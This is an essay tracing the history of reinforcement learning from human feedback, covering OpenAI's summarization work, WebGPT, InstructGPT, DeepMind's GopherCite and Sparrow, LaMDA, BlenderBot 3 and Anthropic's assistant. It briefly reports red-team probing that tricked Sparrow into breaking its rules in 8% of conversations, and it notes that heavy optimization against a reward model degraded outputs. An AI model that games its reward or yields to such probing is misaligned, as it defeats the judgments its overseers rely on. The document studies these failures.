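Ziegler and colleagues called their results mixed and mainly blamed the quality of their data. They had collected judgments continuously during training, which made it hard to notice when labelers were doing the task badly. On the Reddit task, an author and a labeler chose the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two authors and 25% for random choices.

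A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed much of this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the labelers carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers now chose between two summaries, and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 38%, because it is easier to agree on one of two options than on one of four. But the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

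The models were also much larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and were of the same type as GPT-3. Stiennon and colleagues first trained them to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then used 64,832 comparisons to train reward models. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries more often still, about 65% of the time even after a correction for their greater length. That model also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

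This result was far more persuasive than the one from 2019, with two qualifications. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human writing for the imitation models, so part of the advantage may have come from better data. Also, light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavy training still made them worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

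*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objected that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preferences OpenAI used. This seems too strong as a criticism of Stiennon and colleagues, who reported how often people agreed. The objection is fairer if it means that OpenAI, unlike the Heidelberg group in its work on translation, had not tested whether ratings would have been more reliable than comparisons. The paper also remarked that surprisingly little research had been done on how best to learn from real human feedback, so the academic field was active but still small.

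Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI said that their training of language models on human feedback followed papers by Ziegler and colleagues and by Böhm and colleagues at Darmstadt. They also credited the penalty they used to Jaques and colleagues. OpenAI's researchers thus treated the Darmstadt paper as a direct predecessor within a year of its publication.

### What a university could have afforded

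Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days, or about $23,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 5,000 hours at $20 an hour, they cost another $100,000. At these illustrative prices, the total is roughly 300 times the cost of the computing and human judgments for one run of each Atari game in the joint paper. A large research grant could cover it, but few groups in the field would have had that much to spend on one experiment.

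The estimate leaves out the language models, which other teams at OpenAI had already built. Stiennon and colleagues thanked four people for training and evaluating these models and many more for the computing systems. Without OpenAI, a university would most likely have got its model from Google, which supplied the Darmstadt group with BERT. Google researchers also described T5, a model that can write text, in October 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for comparison. Suitable models would probably have existed, but somewhat later than GPT-2.

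Judging by their papers, the academic groups worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI. APRIL ran on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Böhm and colleagues left BERT unchanged, partly because they had little data and partly because training it further on long articles would have taken too much computing power. At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues trained both their reward model and their text-writing model from a network of 774 million parameters.

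OpenAI's first result, however, needed a smaller budget than its 2020 work. The style tasks took 5,000 judgments each, and some experiments used a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. A well-equipped university group could probably have done something similar in 2019 if it had had a suitable language model and thought the experiment worth doing.

Gao and colleagues, in the Darmstadt group, argued that collecting large amounts of feedback to train a single model might suit translation but not summarization, because readers want different things from a summary. They aimed to adapt to each user with as few questions as possible, and tested their system with ten. Böhm and colleagues instead learned one reward for all readers, but used ratings that someone else had paid for. The wish to save human effort led academics away from the experiment that OpenAI ran, as it had in the earlier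 research on robots and simulated tasks.

Scale also affected how promising the method looked. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. A group with small models and a few thousand judgments would have seen weaker results and had less reason to ask for money to go further.

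### The idea and the demonstration

OpenAI's contribution to the idea behind the language result was very different from its contribution to the demonstration. The idea is to use reinforcement learning to train a system that produces text, with rewards from a model built on human judgments. Academics had published it for translation by May 2018 and for summaries by September 2019, slightly before OpenAI's paper. The Heidelberg work on ratings grew out of research older than the joint paper. The idea would almost certainly have arrived without OpenAI, and probably no later than it did.

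OpenAI showed that the procedure works on a large, general-purpose language model, with control over every word and on more than one task. No academic group had published such a demonstration by September 2019, or matched the summarizers that OpenAI described a year later. Little in the academic record suggests that one was about to. Most of the ingredients were public, including the penalty, but the groups that understood the method had small computers and small budgets for human judgments, and were mostly trying to reduce how much computing and human judgment they needed. Without OpenAI, another company with its own large language model would have been more likely than an academic group to provide the demonstration.

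## What does Sparrow show about what DeepMind would have done alone?

Sparrow is limited evidence of what DeepMind would have done alone. DeepMind had a large language model by the end of 2021, and in 2022 it trained two systems on human judgments of their writing: GopherCite, which answered questions with quotations, and Sparrow, a chatbot. It presented Sparrow in September 2022, eight months after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model and two months before ChatGPT. But the Sparrow team followed OpenAI's published method, and one of the team's supervisors had started OpenAI's own work on training language models with human feedback. DeepMind also never released Sparrow to the public.

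### Answers with quotations

Language models often state false things convincingly, and the person judging an answer may not know whether it is true. Checking whether a quotation supports the answer is much easier. For this reason, OpenAI and DeepMind each trained a model to quote its sources, and they published three months apart.

OpenAI's version, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021), gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll and save quotations, which it then used to write an answer. It learned to use the browser from about 6,000 human demonstrations, and a reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons between answers. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a collection taken from Reddit. People preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted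 Reddit answers 69% of the time.

That best model generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of a model trained only by imitation 68% of the time. The figure was 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model, and adding reinforcement learning to the 64-answer method brought no significant benefit.

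In March 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues) introduced GopherCite, which was built from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite passed each question to Google Search unchanged, read the pages that came back, and wrote an answer followed by a quotation. The software restricted quotations to text that appeared in the source, so GopherCite could not invent them.

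The training went in rounds:

1. Paid raters saw two answers to a question. They marked whether each was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better one.
2. Gopher learned to imitate the answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported.
3. A reward model with 7 billion parameters learned from the choices, which eventually covered 33,242 pairs of answers.
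4. Reinforcement learning trained the system to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The team ran this cycle four times for short factual questions and twice more for questions that need an explanation. For its starting data, the team showed Gopher a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 good ones, instead of paying people to write demonstrations.

Raters found GopherCite's answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on short factual questions and 67% of the time on questions from ELI5. When the system declined to answer roughly the third of questions with the lowest reward scores, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. The tests had only 115 and 121 questions. As with WebGPT, the best result on short questions came from picking the best of 64 answers, without reinforcement learning. But on the ELI5 questions, reinforcement learning raised the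 share of good answers from 36% to 46% when the system wrote only one answer per question.

An answer can be supported by a quoted source and still be false. When the researchers asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite's answer was "wings", with a quote from a page about the company's slogan. On a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% both true and informative.

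GopherCite was not a copy of WebGPT. Menick and colleagues called WebGPT partly concurrent work, and they had very probably started before it appeared, since six rounds of collecting judgments and retraining would hardly fit into the three months between the two papers. The two teams also made different choices about browsing and demonstrations. The systems are probably similar because both teams drew on OpenAI's earlier work.

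### InstructGPT

InstructGPT had to handle whatever people asked of it. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. These prompts came from customers or from the contractors themselves. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

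Most of these prompts came from OpenAI's customers. At first, customers rarely wrote instructions to GPT-3, so the contractors had to make some up. OpenAI used these made-up prompts to train an early version on demonstrations alone, put it on a public test page, and collected what people typed. About 46% of the prompts in the reward model's data were requests for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, and 8% were chat.

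Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was first given some examples of what to do. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text when told to be respectful, but was not significantly less biased.

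The customers' prompts seem to have mattered a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, but preferred the models trained on public collections to that same model only 27% and 30% of the time. A laboratory without customers could have copied the algorithm without knowing which requests to train on. DeepMind took its questions from existing collections and from paid participants, which may be one reason it chose narrower tasks.

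### How Sparrow worked

Sparrow was a chatbot designed mainly to answer questions and follow-up questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, began with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model that was stronger than the larger Gopher. They prompted it with a hand-written conversation in which an agent was helpful and polite, and Chinchilla continued in the same manner. This prompted model was the starting point for training and the baseline for most of the tests.

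The researchers divided good behavior into 23 short rules. For example, Sparrow should not make threats, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. The researchers took most of the rules about harm from published research and a legal expert's advice, because the prompted model rarely produced anything harmful unless somebody tried to make it do so.

Paid participants gave two kinds of judgment. In one task, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies, usually two with evidence from Google Search and two without. Sparrow therefore also learned from these choices when to search. In the other task, called adversarial probing, each participant received one rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and then reported whether Sparrow had.

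Each kind of judgment had its own reward model. The preference model scored replies by how much people would like them. The rule model took a conversation and one of the rules as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule, so one network could handle all the rules.

When somebody sent a message, Sparrow wrote eight replies, four of them based on search results, and showed the one with the highest combined score:

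$$R = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{\bar r}} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \right)^{1/n}$$

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ the average preference score, n the number of rules and pᵢ the probability that the reply follows rule i. The first part, the Bradley-Terry formula again, is the probability that people would prefer this reply to an average one. The second part is the geometric mean of the probabilities pᵢ.

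Suppose there are only two rules. One reply has a preference score one point above average, a 90% chance of following one rule and a 40% chance of following the other. Its combined score is 0.73 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.44. Another reply has an average preference score and a 95% chance of following each rule. It gets 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48, so Sparrow shows that one. Each rule counts for less when there are more of them. If the product covers 23 rules, a reply that is certain to follow 22 of them but has only a 10% chance of following the last still keeps about 90% of its score.

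DeepMind trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning with the same two kinds of reward model, adding the preference score to the average rule score. The training data included questions from ELI5, participants' conversations cut off at random points, and hostile questions generated by Chinchilla. Sparrow also generated both sides of conversations, user and agent, and its earlier conversations became starting points for new ones. A penalty for diverging from the original model, like the one OpenAI used in 2019, kept Sparrow from giving the same high-scoring reply every time.

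### How well it did

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. The prompted model scored 61% when it always searched, and 71% when the reward models picked the best of its eight replies. A version with supervised fine-tuning reached 76% with the same selection method, so reinforcement learning added only about two points.

Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, a figure that covers 18 of the 23 rules. But training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, insults, subtle slights, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these, partly to protect participants from upsetting material. Sparrow could also usually find a web page that supported medical advice or a stereotype.

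A supported answer was not always correct here either. Some of the researchers checked 100 conversations and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They rated 63% fully true, compared with 44% for the prompted model without search. They warned that anyone who wanted to could easily catch Sparrow in an error.

The training also made some biases worse. A rule against stereotypes applies to one reply at a time, so a chatbot can always follow it and still, for example, rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues used a scale on which 0 means no bias and 1 means that the model always favors the stereotype. On one test of whom a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, so the share of stereotyped answers went from 53% to 55%. On questions where the right answer was "I don't know", the average score doubled from 0.05 to 0.10,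 with increases in 10 of 11 categories, such as age and disability. Much of this seems to have happened because the trained model answered "I don't know" less often.

### What was DeepMind's own

The most original part of Sparrow was asking people about one rule at a time. Google had done something similar with its chatbot LaMDA, collecting labels for separate rules but not using them separately in training. LaMDA did not use reinforcement learning. Anthropic's early assistant did, but with one reward model for all human feedback.

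Glaese and colleagues tested whether the separate rules justified the extra work. They collected 1,078 conversations with the prompted model. In about half, participants tried to make it break a particular rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Other raters then judged every conversation.

- Raters agreed more about specific rules. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers about specific rules and 0.37 when they asked about harm in general.
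- Participants with a specific rule found problems that others overlooked. People looking for any kind of harm seldom thought of asking for financial advice, even though the instructions listed it.
- The rule model needed less data. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, it gave the higher risk to the right one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained on a single label for harm. With half the data it still managed 81%.

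These results are useful, but they concern how to collect and combine human judgments. They would have improved almost any version of RLHF, and they do not show that DeepMind would have arrived at RLHF for language models by itself.

DeepMind also made its own engineering choices. Both of its teams used a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepMind had published in 2016, while OpenAI used one of its own from 2017. DeepMind also trained Sparrow against itself and against hostile questions from another model, which went beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic had published. As with the joint Atari work, the method evidently did not depend on one laboratory's particular techniques.

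### How far behind was DeepMind?

| System | Laboratory | Date | Language model | Task | Available outside the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | OpenAI | December 2021 | GPT-3 | Answer questions using a web browser | No |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | January 2022 | GPT-3 | Follow written instructions | Yes, to developers |
| GopherCite | DeepMind | March 2022 | Gopher | Answer a question with a quotation | No |
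| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | Chinchilla | Answer questions in conversation | No |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | Successor to GPT-3 | Converse on almost anything | Yes, to everyone |

The gap between OpenAI and DeepMind depends heavily on which systems are compared. GopherCite came three months after WebGPT. Sparrow came eight months after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model, six months after the InstructGPT paper, and about two months before ChatGPT. The gap is longer if measured from September 2019, when OpenAI first trained a general language model with reinforcement learning on human judgments. GopherCite, which clearly did the same, appeared 30 months later.

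Sparrow only partly matches the last of OpenAI's results, a general assistant in public use. It could hold a conversation, which InstructGPT was not specifically built to do, but DeepMind trained and tested Sparrow mainly on factual questions and had not put it into use. Judged on research alone, DeepMind was close behind OpenAI by the autumn of 2022, and it may have published first on conversation.

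### Papers, people and models

DeepMind's teams depended on OpenAI's papers, though they used their own language models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Menick and colleagues wrote that their approach to fine-tuning "follows" the 2017 joint paper and OpenAI's language papers of 2019 and 2020. They also noted that researchers had been developing the method for over a decade, citing the Paris and Darmstadt groups, but they copied the joint paper's training setup. Glaese and colleagues described their cycle of collecting judgments and retraining as similar to those in OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper and the InstructGPT paper, and they credited the summarization paper for the practice of continually adding data from improved models.

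They also depended on Geoffrey Irving. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important place to study human feedback. He left for DeepMind after his team published its first paper in September 2019. Christiano then led the team through the 2020 follow-up.

In a July 2022 AXRP interview, Irving said that he, Christiano and Amodei had turned to language at OpenAI because their safety proposals required people and machines to discuss problems. He said he had "carried that forward at DeepMind doing similar work".

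GopherCite's purpose also came partly from OpenAI. Irving had worked on summarization there because it seemed that a judge would need only the article and the summary. He later concluded that this was wrong, because a good summary may explain jargon or convert a currency using information that isn't in the article. GopherCite let people ask about anything and let the model look up what it needed. It was also a step toward debate, the method he had proposed at OpenAI, since a debate has to end in facts that a person can check.

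According to the two papers' lists of contributions, Irving was one of five people who designed and developed GopherCite's training, and one of two who supervised the project. For Sparrow, he was one of three supervisors and helped with search, the collection of human judgments, the evaluations and the writing. He is not listed among those who built its reward models or its reinforcement learning. The technical leads were Amelia Glaese and Nat McAleese, so VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* somewhat overstated his part by calling him the lead author.

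By 2022, DeepMind had engineers who could do this work without Irving. But Sparrow's four joint first authors, including Glaese and McAleese, had all worked on GopherCite, whose training Irving helped to design. Some of what he brought would have been hard to get from papers. He told AXRP that more rounds with raters had always improved the data, and that he had seen the same thing in other work. OpenAI's first language project had suffered from too few of these rounds.

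Jan Leike moved in the opposite direction, joining OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, according to AXRP. He became one of the two leads of the InstructGPT team. Ouyang and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2018 agenda, which Leike had led, when they state their aim of making a model act as its user intends. InstructGPT would probably have happened without him, because people on Christiano's team had already begun to put the summarization results into practice.

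OpenAI's and DeepMind's 2022 assistants therefore each had a leader who had learned to work with human feedback at the other laboratory. If OpenAI had not existed, Leike might well have stayed at DeepMind. In 2019 he preferred agents that act in the world to language models, but his move suggests that he had changed his mind by 2021, and he could have changed it at DeepMind too. It is harder to guess what Irving would have done. If he had worked somewhere else, he might have taken up language models just as early, possibly at DeepMind. If he had left the field, DeepMind would have lacked the person who brought it this line of work.

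### Why DeepMind did not release it

Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types", and that they were not close to commercial uses. Glaese and colleagues likewise wrote in the paper that the rules needed substantial expansion before any real-world use.

However, these flaws cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's models had similar flaws. InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 and still made up facts, but OpenAI made it the default. The two organizations differed in how good a system had to be before they would let people use it.

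The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor* reports that Google had shown several chatbots without turning any into a product, and that Google gave security concerns as the main reason. Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in 2026, also thinks that belonging to Google held DeepMind back. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) summarizes his view that Google had working prototypes but moved slowly because it was concerned for its reputation. This summary is second-hand, but it fits what Google said at the time.

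DeepMind began to talk about releasing Sparrow only after ChatGPT had succeeded. In January 2023 Hassabis said that a private beta might come that year, The Independent reported, but in the same interview, Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, he advised against moving fast. In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that a wider release was still only planned for some time that year. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis*, he told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that he knew such systems well and was mainly surprised by how users reacted. He said Google and DeepMind were researching them too but had not released them for testing.

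ChatGPT's release date may have been partly an accident. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, recounts that AI companies had generally been careful about releases until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in response to a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. If so, the two months between Sparrow and ChatGPT are very weak evidence of which laboratory was ahead in research.

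If Christiano is right about why ChatGPT succeeded, the decision to release it mattered more than the training. In the comments under his retrospective, he put more weight on two other differences from earlier models: OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and had made it much easier to try. DeepMind had a model trained for conversation before ChatGPT, but only its researchers and paid participants could talk to it. Without OpenAI, DeepMind would have had even less reason to let the public use it, and a public assistant could have come much later than the research behind it.

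### Why the gap is not the delay

The eight months between InstructGPT and Sparrow show how quickly DeepMind could follow OpenAI when it could read OpenAI's papers and employed one of OpenAI's former team leaders. Without OpenAI, DeepMind would have had to discover that the method works on large language models and learn how to train and supervise the people who judge the model's answers. OpenAI's disappointing 2019 summaries had left some doubt about whether the method worked on such models.

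A rough comparison suggests how much time this help may have saved DeepMind. OpenAI started its larger language project in 2018 and made InstructGPT its default in January 2022, which took three to four years. Irving joined DeepMind between September 2019 and September 2020, and Sparrow appeared two to three years later. If DeepMind had started when it did but taken as long as OpenAI, Sparrow would have come about a year later. But some of that difference has other causes. OpenAI's team had to build much of its infrastructure while GPT-2 was still in development, and DeepMind's team had much stronger models to work with.

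It is less certain when DeepMind would have started. Its program for learning from human feedback had been running since 2018 without training a model to write, and it turned to language when Irving arrived. The researchers who built Gopher would probably have wanted to make it more useful and less prone to inventing facts, and Leike or another colleague could have suggested reward modeling. That might have happened as soon as Gopher was ready or a year or two later. We can't tell which from Sparrow, because by then the people who would have had to think of it were already working with Irving.

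GopherCite and Sparrow show that DeepMind was able to build such systems by 2022. The eight-month gap could overstate the delay in a world without OpenAI, because DeepMind's researchers might have moved to language sooner if OpenAI had not already been working on it. But this probably matters less than the help they received, so the gap is more likely to understate the delay.

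## Were other laboratories bound to adopt the method?

Other companies would very likely have trained chatbots on people's judgments without OpenAI's example, because Google and Meta were already doing so by 2022. It is less clear when they would have added reinforcement learning, or whether they would have needed it. Google's LaMDA used most of the method but left out reinforcement learning. Meta's researchers knew about InstructGPT and chose a different method. Neither company released a chatbot trained with RLHF until after ChatGPT succeeded.

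### The argument under Christiano's retrospective

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The main critic in the comments, whom Christiano calls Oliver, argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Oliver estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

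The critic did not think other laboratories would have adopted RLHF anyway. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on AI capabilities had set it up except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. The critic said this interval was a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022. The longer interval strengthens the critic's argument, because the other laboratories had an extra year to act.

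OpenAI worked on RLHF before it mattered much to anyone's products, and Christiano expected that other laboratories would have taken it up once it became commercially important. If they never had, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, not that nobody had tried.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano wrote that it was never plausible that nobody would think of using reinforcement learning on language models. He based this partly on conversations with people at OpenAI before he began the work, so his view is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. The critic suspected that even John Schulman would have dropped RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wants to make useful things.

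The critic's claim about other laboratories is wrong as worded, because DeepMind had already presented GopherCite and Sparrow. But Irving helped supervise both, so neither meets the critic's narrower demand for work by teams without ties to Christiano's organization.

Later events support Christiano. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a 2023 survey of more than 250 papers, describes RLHF as the central alignment technique behind GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2. Google and Meta had taken it up within about eight months of ChatGPT's release. They evidently had the skills and the money but had lacked a strong enough reason. But by then they had OpenAI's published method and proof that the public wanted such a product, so their speed does not show when they would have started without either.

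### What Google and Meta built instead

LaMDA was Google's family of chatbot models, the largest with 137 billion parameters. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the paper describing their training, appeared in January 2022, the month InstructGPT became OpenAI's default. Crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and five other workers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting. Another 8,000 conversations supplied safety labels, and in some of these workers tried to provoke the model. The team then trained LaMDA to predict all these labels, so a single network both wrote replies and scored them.

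In conversation, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, discarded any with a low safety score and showed the one with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

LaMDA scores each candidate reply by adding three times the probability that it is sensible to the probabilities that it is specific and that it is interesting. A reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 3.3, and one with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 scores 3.6. LaMDA therefore shows the second, although it is slightly less likely to make sense.

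The team also used the scores to pick the best 800,000 of 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data, then trained LaMDA to imitate them. LaMDA's development therefore included human judgments, a learned model of those judgments, and further training on dialogue that scored highly. RLHF differs in that the system learns from scores for its own attempts, rather than from existing dialogue selected by score.

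The missing step, reinforcement learning, may have mattered less than it seems. With both WebGPT and Sparrow, choosing among several answers had helped more than reinforcement learning did. But this selection takes a lot of computation. Even before its extra training, LaMDA generated 16 candidates for every reply it showed. A company with millions of users would want a model that writes a good reply the first time. It could train one either with reinforcement learning or by having the model imitate its own best replies.

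LaMDA is probably a better example of independent work than Sparrow. Thoppilan and colleagues credited earlier chatbots, including Google's Meena and Facebook's first BlenderBot, for their method of detecting unsafe replies. They did cite WebGPT, as a similar approach to looking up facts.

Meta's BlenderBot 3, from August 2022, is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) built *BlenderBot 3* on OPT-175B, Meta's openly available model of the same size as GPT-3, and made learning from people a central aim. They put the chatbot on a public web page for adults in the United States, with buttons for approving or disapproving of each message.

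Before the release, Meta's researchers had compared several kinds of human feedback on two smaller chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. People could rate a message as good or bad, write a better reply, or correct one part of the system, for example by suggesting a better search query. The researchers used the ratings either to rerank finished replies or, in a method called DIRECTOR, to train a classifier that steered the choice of each word. The table shows the percentage of replies that people judged good.

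| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Good/bad ratings, reranking | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good/bad ratings, DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Better replies written by people | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to parts of the system | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Corrections and ratings, DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Corrections helped more than ratings alone, so Meta had reason to prefer supervised training. The released version learned only from the corrections, and people judged 64.8% of its replies good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B prompted with examples. But the comparison did not include reinforcement learning. Shuster and colleagues cited both InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, and mentioned ranking replies as one way to collect feedback. Meta was well funded, had a large language model, was interested in human feedback and knew about OpenAI's paper, but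 it had not adopted RLHF.

Meta's reluctance did not last. According to its July 2023 report on Llama 2, many of the researchers began the project preferring supervised data, and reinforcement learning had a reputation among language researchers for being obscure and unstable. They changed their minds because it proved effective and saved time and money. Researchers at Meta might have learned this without ChatGPT, but there is no sign that they were about to.

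Convenience cannot fully explain ChatGPT's success, because BlenderBot 3 had a simple chat page almost four months earlier. Christiano thought that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker than GPT-3.5, the series behind ChatGPT. Meta was behind in model strength. Interconnects' *The RLHF battle lines are drawn* estimated in 2023 that open-source developers were about a year and a half behind, partly by treating Meta's OPT as a follower of GPT-3.

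### Anthropic's early assistant

Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the three OpenAI researchers on the 2017 joint paper, helped to found Anthropic in 2021. In April 2022 the company published a paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues on an assistant trained with RLHF. Crowd workers chatted with the assistant and chose the more helpful of two replies, and in separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful replies. Anthropic updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week with new judgments.

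This is good evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI if the same researchers had worked somewhere else, though the critic was right not to count it as evidence of independent discovery. The researchers left OpenAI, and a little over a year later, within weeks of the InstructGPT paper, a new company had a working RLHF assistant. They took their experience with them, but not OpenAI's language models.

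| System | What people supplied | Reinforcement learning? | Connection to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, January 2022 | Ratings of single replies | No | Little beyond published papers |
| Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 | Choices between two replies | Yes | Founders came from OpenAI |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Corrections to parts of the system | No | Knew OpenAI's papers |
| Sparrow, September 2022 | Choices among replies, reports of broken rules | Yes | Followed OpenAI's papers; a supervisor came from OpenAI |

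In these four cases, the laboratories that used reinforcement learning were the ones with senior people from OpenAI's RLHF work. This supports the critic only weakly, because there are just four cases, and DeepMind and Anthropic also had safety teams with their own reasons to want the method.

### Would imitation have been enough?

If supervised fine-tuning alone could produce a good assistant, other laboratories had less reason to adopt RLHF, and its absence would have mattered less. After its initial training, a language model only continues text. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of a model prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator. Another model, which has had post-training (everything done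 to a model after the initial stage), gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

Before InstructGPT came out, other groups had found a way to teach models to follow instructions without RLHF. In September 2021 Google researchers introduced FLAN, a version of the 137-billion-parameter model underlying LaMDA. They rewrote more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions and trained the model on the correct answers rather than on human preferences. A month later BigScience, a research collaboration organized by the company Hugging Face, published T0, a much smaller model trained in a similar way.

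FLAN and T0 are good evidence that instruction-following would have arrived on time without OpenAI, but they were not general assistants. Most of their training tasks had short, definite answers, while OpenAI's customers often wanted help with writing. Models trained on these two public task collections did poorly in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT. The obvious remedy was to pay for better examples to imitate, which needs no reward model.

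OpenAI's own products allow a more direct comparison, because text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised learning and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier post that had blamed RLHF for odd behavior in text-davinci-002. Even someone studying the model closely had not been able to tell from its behavior that OpenAI had trained it without RLHF.

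On standard tests the two models were about equal. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared them and four related models on 21 language-understanding datasets. The RLHF model matched its predecessor on most tasks and did worse on two, classifying sentiment and judging whether sentences mean the same thing. On identifying opinions in laptop reviews, for example, the older model scored 86.4% and the newer one 83.8% when given no examples. With three examples, the older model scored 85.4% and the newer one 85.9%.

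*How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) found that both models clearly beat text-davinci-001 on most such tasks. OpenAI trained 001 and 002 with the same supervised method but started 002 from a stronger model. Much of the improvement users noticed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT therefore probably came from better underlying models, which weakens the critic's claim that RLHF was nearly the only difference.

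RLHF did better when the task was open-ended or came without examples. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested the older and newer models on 250 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. With four examples in the prompt, the older model classified 91.6% correctly and the newer one 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher. It also wrote rhyming poems when asked, which the older model mostly failed to do. But it was wordier, averaging 42 words for a one-sentence summary, compared with the older model's 23. Scale had supplied the human feedback that OpenAI used, so it had an interest in a favorable result, though it also reported the newer model's losses.

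Commenters on the retrospective also disagreed. One who worked with the models most days thought the large improvement came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another, who had given text-davinci-002 informal Turing tests, found within hours of ChatGPT's release that it was much better at conversation.

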